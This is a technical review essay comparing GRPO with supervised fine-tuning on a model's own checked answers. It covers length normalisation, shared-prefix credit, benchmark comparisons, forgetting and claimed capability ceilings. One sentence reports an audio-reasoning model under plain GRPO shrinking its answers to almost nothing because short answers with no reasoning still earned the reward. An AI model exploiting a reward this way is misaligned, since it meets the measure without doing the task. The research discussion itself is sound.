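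The experiment doesn't show that shared credit is the cause, because it includes no run with separate credit for each token. Such a run would also produce one gradient contribution per response, and those contributions might be just as similar. With groups of two, the maximum effective rank is 2, so an effective rank of 2 isn't a collapse. Mishra and colleagues also point to the advantages in a group adding up to zero, but multiplying each response's gradient by a nonzero number doesn't change the number of independent directions.

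Their last objection concerns agents that receive a reward after each turn. GRPO compares the total reward with the value of the starting state, so they conclude that the group baseline is exact for single-turn answers but biased over several turns. Suppose the expected total reward is 1.0 at the start, and the agent earns 1.0 in the first turn, with another 0.5 expected from there. In the second turn, GRPO's advantage is too high by $1.0 + 0.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$, on average, for every action the agent could take.

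This error in the advantage does not change the average gradient. The extra 0.5 depends only on what has already happened, so it acts as a baseline, and Mishra and colleagues prove earlier in the same paper that such a term cancels. The single-turn case is also inexact for individual tokens. If a response has already gone wrong beyond recovery, its later tokens have a true advantage of zero, but GRPO gives them a negative advantage. Both errors add noise, which will affect long tasks with many rewards more.

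### Step rewards from shared openings

GRPO distinguishes between steps when several responses in a group begin with the same text. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that in this case GRPO behaves as though it had a process reward model, which is a model that scores intermediate steps.

In the earlier group of eight, the two correct responses had advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones had −0.58. Suppose four responses, including both correct ones, open with the same sentence. The advantages applied to that sentence are two of +1.73 and two of −0.58, which add up to +2.31. The average reward of those four responses is 0.5. A response with that reward would have an advantage of +0.58, and the total is four times that. If the other four responses share a different opening, its total is −2.31. Any words that all eight share have a total of zero.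 The responses that continue a shared opening thus provide an estimate of its value.

The theorem holds when GRPO makes one update per batch and averages over all tokens in the group. If it instead divides by each response's length, the responses' gradient contributions on a shared opening no longer add up in this way.

Sullivan and Koller measured how often responses overlap by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no responses that began the same way, and with 36 per group, every group had some. But a single shared word counts as overlap, and all the tokens in a response after the last shared one still get the same reward. The shared portion of the text grew during training as the responses became more alike.

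In signed filtered SFT, the weights in a group need not add up to zero. If two of eight responses are correct, the opening words that all eight share receive a total weight of −2, whereas GRPO gives them zero. The signed method therefore makes those words less likely, even though the correct responses also begin with them. These effects cancel out over many groups.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO. If one excellent response and two failures share an opening, that opening can receive a negative weight, which is applied three times, once for each response. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of responses that share the text up to that point. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. But if the goal is to maximize expected reward, an opening that usually fails under the current policy should get a negative weight,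 and frequent openings should count more often. λ-GRPO's gradient is therefore biased, which seems to have helped on these small models.

### Dividing by length

Standard GRPO divides by answer length, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. In the same group of eight, a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token at 100 tokens and 0.00145 at 400. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.0173 per token at 100 tokens and 0.0043 at 400.

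Giving every token the same credit doesn't require dividing by the response length. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, and the policy gradient doesn't divide that sum by the number of tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which replaces the response length with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation, but still gives every token in a response the same advantage. They also found the length division in five popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it, and suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code.

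Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew longer at first while the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the rise in reward had slowed, but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Since Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the length division may not be the only cause of the longer responses. On Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation also led to longer responses, with lower final performance.

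Samineni and colleagues measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately while training Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened only slightly. Signed filtered SFT, which also kept the length division, showed the same pattern. When they trained on correct answers alone, the lengths of both stayed roughly constant.

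Dividing by response length can explain this pattern. Once a response contains a fatal mistake, almost every continuation is wrong, and the longest gets the smallest penalty per token, so the model learns to keep writing. Without the division, all continuations would be weighted equally, and their updates would cancel on average.

Selection may also contribute. As training progresses, the problems that the model still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which call for longer attempts. The number of wrong answers fell during the run, so their average length is taken over a changing set of problems. *R²PO* (2026) compared lengths on 100 GSM8K test problems and found that wrong answers grew only slightly under GRPO, from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

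The division doesn't necessarily make responses longer overall. Suppose correct and wrong answers to a prompt are equally long on average, and the success rate is 25 percent at every length. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so short and long answers both have an average weight of zero. Signed filtered SFT, before it drops any groups, has an average weight of −0.25, so the division favours longer answers. Training on correct answers alone has an average weight of +0.25, so the division favours shorter ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias in GRPO as minor because the contributions of correct and wrong samples roughly balance.

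This also weakens an argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that hard training sets lengthen responses because most samples are wrong. A hard prompt gets more wrong answers, but each has a smaller weight.

### Whether longer responses help

Results from a much larger model contradict the idea that length division causes responses to grow. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model with and without length division. Responses stayed the same length with it and grew considerably without it. One explanation is that this model gained from longer reasoning. Under length division, each token in a correct 4,000-token answer gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token answer, so the division can hold back useful growth as well as encourage rambling.

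DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero doesn't fit the account based on wrong answers either. Liu and colleagues compared it with its base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that correct and wrong answers both became about eight times longer. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Correct answers will have grown partly because the trained model could solve harder problems, but a bias towards short correct answers cannot explain the growth.

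Longer correct answers still don't prove that the extra text is useful, because a habit learned on one problem can spread to others. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that the model already solved in every attempt at the start of training. GRPO's advantages are all zero on these problems, so they provide no reward signal for changing the answers, yet the answers grew longer. SFT from the same base model also lengthened them. Tang and colleagues saw similar growth on easy problems. When they raised the maximum response length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became nearly twice as long but the reward barely improved.

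The task matters as well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under plain GRPO shrank to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward with short answers and no written reasoning.

For difficult mathematics, at least some of the extra length is useful computation. Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model to answer in three modes with different length limits. The table shows its accuracy on AIME 2026 and the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder competition.

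| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both competitions. Going from medium to high more than doubled the number of tokens used and raised accuracy by 0.6 and 4.3 points. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate reasoning length across three models and six benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

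An earlier stage of the same trillion-parameter project shows that training can produce useful reasoning and redundant text at the same time. After the first round of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct answer to each problem, had the model cut the parts it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2 to 88.1 percent, even though the training answers were shorter.

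## Experiments that replace GRPO with supervised training

With only five responses per prompt, GRPO and signed filtered SFT weight prompts so similarly that they should reach similar scores. Samineni and colleagues tested this prediction on six language models. Their supervised runs differed from GRPO only in the weights and in leaving out the KL penalty. The comparison therefore tests whether GRPO's weights matter, but not whether a model can learn as well from answers it did not generate.

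### Constant weights instead of advantages

The problems came from GSM8K (about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing) and Countdown (8,000 for training and 1,000 for testing). Each Countdown problem had three or four two-digit numbers and a two-digit target. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

GSM8K runs lasted 145 steps, which Samineni and colleagues describe as five passes through the data. Five passes in 145 steps would take a batch of about 256 prompts, but they state a batch of 64. On Countdown, the smallest model trained for 600 steps and the others for 300. The two largest models trained for 200 steps on GSM8K with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and keeps the original parameters fixed.

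Besides the signed method, the researchers tested training on correct answers alone and on wrong answers alone. The first table shows the percentage of test problems that each of two Qwen-2.5 base models solved.

| Method | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
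| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Signed (both) | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The second table covers the other four models. For MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the models trained on GSM8K.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Correct only | Signed |
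|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.07 | 82.4 | not tested | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.27 | 92.1 | not tested | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 35.78 | 62.01 | 57.31 | 63.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.13 | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 23.40 | 33.02 | 25.40 | 30.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.80 | 34.00 | 48.60 | 49.40 |
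| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 0.01 | 55.96 | 56.92 | 54.91 |

On GSM8K, the signed method scored within two percentage points of GRPO for all six models. PPO did no better, scoring 91.8 percent on Qwen3-8B and 81.9 percent on DeepSeek-Math.

GSM8K is a weak test of the difference, though. Even training only on wrong answers, which never directly raises the probability of a correct one, came within about two points of GRPO on it. This can work because giving correct answers a weight of 0 and wrong answers a weight of −1 is REINFORCE with a baseline of one, which still raises the success probability on average when the samples come from the current model.

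On Countdown, the same method ended at zero with both models. The dropped groups may explain this. If the algorithm skips every group without a correct answer, wrong answers count only when a correct one is in the same group. At a success rate of 1 percent and with equal weights, wrong answers alone provide only 4 percent of the average push that correct answers alone do, according to Davis and Recht's formula, and nearly everything else in the update is noise.

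### How much "comparable" can mean

Several of the scores before training are too low to reflect what the models could do. Samineni and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 0.07 percent for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, but Shao and colleagues, who built the model, reported 82.9 percent. Most likely the model wrote its answers in a format the grading program did not recognise. In that case, training mainly taught the model the expected format, and its scores of 82 to 84 percent afterwards are no real improvement in mathematics.

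The smallest Qwen model's speed of learning supports the same conclusion. If it really had a 0.07 percent chance of solving each GSM8K problem, only about one group in 286 would contain a correct answer, and the rest would contribute nothing. Yet the model reached 55 percent in 145 steps. A large gain shared by all methods is therefore weak evidence that they teach reasoning equally well.

Some of the score differences could also be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 problems, two equally good models can easily differ by about 2 points when accuracy is near 92 percent and 4 points when it is near 70 percent. The GSM8K differences between GRPO and the signed method are all within this range. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, the signed method trailed GRPO by 5.5 points, slightly more than the choice of test problems would explain, and training on correct answers alone trailed by 17.9 points.

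Training runs vary too, because they sample different responses. Samineni and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so we don't know how much a second GRPO run would differ from the first. Removing the KL penalty changed the 0.5B model's Countdown score by 4.7 points, almost as much as the 5.5-point gap between GRPO and the signed method on the larger model. That gap could be a real effect of the weights or luck.

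The largest discrepancy is on MATH-500. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.00 percent with GRPO, below the untrained model, and 49.40 percent with signed SFT. Samineni and colleagues describe signed SFT's lead as slight, but the 15-point gap is about five times the standard error for 500 problems. The result shows that two models can score within about a point of each other on the task they were trained on and still perform very differently on another. It doesn't establish that signed SFT transfers better, since GRPO led by 2.8 points on the 1B model.

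Llama-3.2-1B learned nothing on Countdown under any method, presumably because it almost never found a correct answer to learn from. Its matching results therefore also don't show whether the methods are equivalent.

### Which answers and prompts to keep

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison of the same kind in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four responses per prompt. They tuned each algorithm separately and averaged 16 attempts at every test problem to reduce noise. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

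| Method | Answers used | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct only, with ratios and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | All, with weights of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | As REINFORCE, without uniform groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | All, with advantages as weights | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | All, with a value network | 52.5 | 26.9 |

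RAFT is plain iterative SFT on filtered samples, and RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping to handle reused samples. Together, these additions gained 3.8 points on Qwen, closing nearly all of the gap between RAFT and GRPO without using any wrong answers. Importance ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

Reinforce-Rej is the signed method of Samineni and colleagues with weights twice as large. It uses wrong answers from every group that also has a correct one, and its averages were 0.1 points above GRPO's on both models. The experiment therefore supports the main result of Samineni and colleagues with better measurements than their own, although they mistakenly describe Reinforce-Rej as leaving out wrong answers and falling slightly short of GRPO.

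RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed down after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ model had dropped sharply, meaning that its next-token probabilities were concentrated on fewer options and its solutions were less varied. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on wrong answers, as GRPO does, helps to keep the model exploring. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 also kept entropy from collapsing and improved RAFT++ later in training, so using wrong answers isn't the only way to preserve variety.

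They then changed REINFORCE one piece at a time to find out why GRPO beat it. Dropping prompts where every sampled answer was wrong helped the most. Dropping prompts where every answer was correct did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring the prompts with only wrong answers.

The variant that subtracts the group's mean reward doesn't fit that conclusion. Like dropping all-wrong prompts, it gives their answers zero weight, so it should have helped as much. But the reward did not improve, and the model moved further from its starting point. With four responses per prompt, this variant's weights differ from GRPO's by at most about 15 percent, apart from an overall scale, yet GRPO performed well. Either training is very sensitive to small changes in weights, or results vary as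 much from run to run as they do between methods.

The theory also doesn't explain why prompts with only wrong answers hurt training, since those answers should help on average when they are freshly sampled. The harm would have to come from noise or from reusing samples after the policy has changed.

### Wrong answers and fresh samples in larger models

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested GRPO without wrong answers and, separately, without fresh samples, at three model sizes. The models judged code rather than solving problems. Given two to five programs for the same task, a model had to pick the only correct one by reasoning about them, without running any. Random guessing would succeed 32 percent of the time. All methods started from models that had already learned to write out long reasoning and made the same number of gradient updates.

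Models trained with GRPO picked the correct program 44.4 percent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 65.1 percent at 7 billion and 80.5 percent at 14 billion. Models trained with RAFT scored about 12.6 points lower at every size. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3 percent, no better than chance, and the larger ones' reward stopped rising or fell during training.

That gap is far larger than the one Xiong and colleagues found between RAFT++ and GRPO in mathematics. The form of the task may explain the difference. A model choosing among a few programs often picks the right one by luck, and RAFT then reinforces all the reasoning that led to the guess. GRPO does this too, but it also lowers the probability of similar reasoning when the guess is wrong. In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely ends in the right number, so training on correct answers reinforces less of it.

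Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether fresh samples matter by training with DPO, which uses a fixed set of paired good and bad answers. DPO trailed GRPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 6.7 points at 14 billion, where it used less than a fifth as much compute per step. Formatting explains part of the gap at the smaller size, because the DPO model gave a readable verdict in only 43 percent of cases. DPO also uses a different loss from GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

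A version of GRPO that made several updates with each batch of samples is a cleaner test, because it keeps GRPO's loss. It scored 5.4, 9.6 and 5.3 points below ordinary GRPO on the smallest, middle and largest models, respectively. Training on even slightly old samples therefore lowered scores noticeably on this task.

These ingredients made little difference on the hardest comparisons, in which the wrong programs passed at least 70 percent of the tests. At 14 billion parameters, RAFT scored 65.2 percent, GRPO 66.8 and DPO 67.6. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain here too.

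### Answers from another source

Many studies that compare reinforcement learning with SFT train the SFT model on answers from people, search programs or other models. These studies change both the data source and the loss, so we can't tell from their results whether GRPO is equivalent to SFT on a model's own answers.

In the best-known example, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT and then continued with either more SFT or PPO. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24, and the other was following directions through city streets. The researchers then tested the models with a changed rule in each task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the test replaced "north" and "east" with "left"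 and "right". The table shows accuracy in percent under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to navigate with the new directions, while PPO improved it. But besides using a different loss, the PPO runs trained the model on its own attempts and let it read the verifier's response after each attempt and try again.

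Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the SFT failure to the prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In every Sokoban training prompt, the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the moves had different names in the test prompt, Qwen's success rate fell from 98 percent to zero.

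In a fake version of the puzzle, the prompt specified the new names but only the old ones worked. Qwen solved 93 percent of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. Using random words for the moves in each training example raised the success rate with unfamiliar names to between 84 and 92 percent.

Varied prompts did not help with larger grids or more boxes. For those, Lin and colleagues added written reasoning to the training answers. The table gives Qwen's percentage success rate for each training recipe, using the hardest of the three sets of new names.

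| Training | Original puzzle | New names | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98 | 0 | 64 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 53 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 74 | 40 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 34 | 10 |

The best SFT recipe beat GRPO in every column and in all but one of the card-game tests. The exception was a game with five cards, where Llama solved 37 percent after GRPO and 23 percent after SFT.

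This result shows that a poor choice of training data can look like a fault of the SFT loss. It does not show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They kept only its correct answers, so SFT passed on what reinforcement learning had found. The GRPO runs were also weak in places, with Llama solving only 43 percent of the original Sokoban puzzles.

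Stopping training too early can also mislead. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that models trained on long written reasoning first get worse on unfamiliar tasks, then recover and eventually surpass the base model, so a short run would show only the decline. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes an explanation based on the training data, in this case for models that handle images, and suggests filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL.

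### Forgetting

A model that trains on one task often gets worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much of this forgetting SFT and GRPO cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. Because settings that reduce forgetting also reduce learning, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs for each method. Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT models that reached similar scores on the new tasks forgot much more, especially after training on mathematics.

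In this comparison, SFT trained on answers from an outside source, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers, including wrong ones. Either the source of the answers or the use of wrong ones could explain the difference in results. A further experiment on the chemistry questions separated these two explanations.

| Data | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
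| Fixed answers from outside | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Like DPO, SimPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is SFT on the model's own newly sampled correct answers, so a supervised loss can preserve old abilities as well as GRPO does. Shenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent study by Lai and colleagues, which attributed the preservation of old abilities to training on wrong answers.

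Of the quantities tested, the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on prompts from the new task best predicted forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it accounted for 71 percent. Changes in the parameters or in internal activations were much weaker predictors.

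In the small experiment, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. This let Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the loss used to learn it.

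Their theoretical explanation is less secure than their experiments. They prove that policy gradients converge to the fully successful policy closest to the base model, but only by treating training as a series of exact projections. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, that policy would keep the ratio of A to B at 4 to 1, but small gradient steps pushed it past 50 to 1. Training a model on its own samples may keep it close to its starting point in practice without leading to the closest possible solution.

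In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) found with Qwen3-0.6B-Base that SFT on outside answers does not always cause forgetting. Nie trained the model to improve on GSM8K in every run, and used TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and MMLU (a test of general knowledge) to measure what it retained.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
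| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

Mild SFT improved GSM8K performance more than reinforcement learning did and preserved the model's other abilities at least as well. Aggressive SFT, with a high learning rate and five passes through the data, reduced performance on every task tested, including GSM8K.

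In the distillation run, the student model wrote the beginning of an answer, the damaged model continued it, and the student trained on the continuation. The student outperformed its teacher on all three tests. Nie takes this as evidence that it matters which model writes the beginning of the training text. But the student also started from the undamaged base model, and it may simply have moved less far towards the teacher. The study did not train a second student on complete answers by the same teacher, which would have shown which explanation is right. A variant in which the student matched only the teacher's next-token probabilities collapsed to 4 percent on GSM8K, so the student's own openings were not enough.

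### Which ingredient carries the gains

The table shows what share of GRPO's improvement over the starting model the simpler methods achieve, so that the ingredients can be compared across models. The last two rows use results from Xiong and colleagues, and the rest use results from Samineni and colleagues. The table leaves out MATH-500, the Countdown run in which no method improved the model, and the two models without a correct-only run. In the last two rows, the correct-only column uses RAFT++ because it includes ratios and clipping, as the runs in the other rows do.

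| Model and test | Correct answers only | Both, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 82% | 104% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 72% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 117% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 75% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 102% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three benchmarks | 99% | 100% |
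| Llama-3.2-3B, three benchmarks | 95% | 101% |

Supervised training on correct answers sampled from the model achieves more than 80 percent of GRPO's gain in seven of the nine rows. Where the model first had to learn the answer format, this share probably overstates how well the method replaces GRPO, because any method that rewards accepted answers will teach the format.

For Qwen models, part of the gain may not depend on correctness. Samineni and colleagues cite a finding that random rewards can also produce strong results in these models, and take it as a sign that exact advantages are unimportant. But random rewards change how much each response counts in training and also stop the verifier from separating right answers from wrong ones. The Llama results are therefore better evidence for filtering.

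Wrong answers contribute less, and their effect varies more. They made a large difference to the 1.5B model on Countdown and to the code judges, but very little to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They seem most useful when correct answers are poor evidence of good reasoning, or when a run is long enough for the model's outputs to lose variety.

The effect of fresh samples is harder to assess, because every method in the table uses them. The code-judging experiments suggest that they improve accuracy, and *RL's Razor* suggests that they limit forgetting. But *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that trains on samples from the base model, and only at points where the next-token prediction is uncertain. The method matches or exceeds models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks, using a small fraction of the compute. NFT's results with 16 updates per batch also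 suggest that samples need not be completely fresh. For mathematics, training on the model's own answers may matter more than using answers from its latest version.

GRPO's particular weights contribute the least. Equal weights achieved 89 to 104 percent of GRPO's gain, and the exceptions are small enough to be noise. However, these experiments used only four or five responses per prompt and did not test equal weights with larger groups, where the two sets of weights differ more.

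## Whether the equivalence limits what can be learned

If supervised training on a model's own checked answers does nearly as well as GRPO, one might conclude that neither can teach the model anything new. Yuan and Xie come close to this with their "capability ceiling", which they contrast with the record of game-playing programs. Neither they nor Samineni and colleagues set out the reasoning in steps, but it needs something like the following:

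1. GRPO's update is a weighted log-likelihood update on responses that the model has sampled.
2. Such an update makes only sampled responses more likely.
3. The model samples only responses that the base model could already produce.
4. Training therefore cannot give the model a capability that the base model lacked.

Step 1 holds for fresh samples under the conditions of the derivation. Step 2 is false for a neural network, and whether step 3 is true depends on what "could" means.

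### Support, reach and representational power

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the base model's support contains every finite response unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. In this sense step 3 is true but rules nothing out. Training can raise the probability of a correct proof from $10^{-12}$ to one half without changing the support.

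A base model's practical reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within a given sampling budget. If its success probability $p$ on a problem is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples will rarely include a success. At $p = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one success is 1.3 percent in 128 samples and 63 percent in 10,000, so whether the model "could" solve the problem depends on the budget.

Representational power is what the network can compute with some setting of its parameters. It depends on the architecture, the input and how much text the network may write before it answers. GRPO and SFT adjust the same parameters of the same network, and if SFT were run on enough samples from a GRPO-trained policy, the best fit would be that policy. In this sense reinforcement learning cannot go beyond supervised learning, but the same is true of any method that trains the same network.

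A real limit would have to be one of practical reach.

### Prompts without a single success

With $p = 0.0001$ and eight samples per prompt, about one group in 1,250 contains a success. The others provide no gradient from the reward. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls this exploration stagnation. If a training run visits the prompt 100 times and $p$ stays the same, the chance of at least one success is about 8 percent.

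A KL penalty still affects training on prompts where every sample gets the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which 512 samples from a small Qwen model were either all correct or all wrong. The penalty dominated the update on these problems, so training on them mainly kept the model close to its starting point.

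Davis and Recht argue that no version of policy gradient will make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. This is the best argument for a ceiling on what can be learned, and it applies to both GRPO and filtered SFT.

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) drew 64 responses from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 2,000 competition problems, and 147 problems had no correct response. They then trained the model on all 2,000 with GRPO. On the 147, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from about 2 percent to about 24 percent over the first 300 to 400 steps, then levelled off. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of them.

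A change from no successes to one can also be luck. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and tested it on each problem with 64 samples. They continued training twice from the same checkpoint. On average, 120 problems gained a first success and 116 lost theirs in one continuation, and 118 gained and 103 lost in the other. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 1 percent, the problem would switch between "solved" and "unsolved" about half the time from one 64-sample test to the next, so many of these jumps probably involved no learning.

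GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers that are all wrong. This is partly a design choice, because GRPO compares answers only by their rewards. Zhu and colleagues instead rank the wrong answers by how uncertain the model was early in each one, relative to the rest of it. They penalize most heavily the answers with the most early uncertainty, on the theory that these are the easiest to redirect. They report gains in pass@256 of 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or about three and two of the 30 problems in each competition.

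### The cost of finding a rare response

Yuan and Xie support their ceiling with a theorem by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* It concerns coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to the responses of a better policy. The better policy here is $\pi^*_\beta$, the one that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any response:

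$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the hardest cases, any algorithm must draw a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\big\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\,\big\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward. For a single prompt with a 0/1 reward, the formula for the best penalised policy gives $C_{\text{cov}} = 1/\big(p + (1-p)e^{-1/\beta}\big)$. With $p = 0.0001$:

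| Penalty $\beta$ | $e^{1/\beta}$ | Coverage coefficient | Success rate of the best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 146 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, the coefficient is close to $1/p$, the average number of samples needed to find one success. With a strong penalty, it is smaller, but only because the best policy stays close to the base model and still fails most of the time.

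Foster and colleagues note that the coverage coefficient can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, so the exponential term is an upper bound on that coefficient. Yuan and Xie interpret the term as the work required for a brute-force search through the responses, but it does not describe a second way to find the answer.

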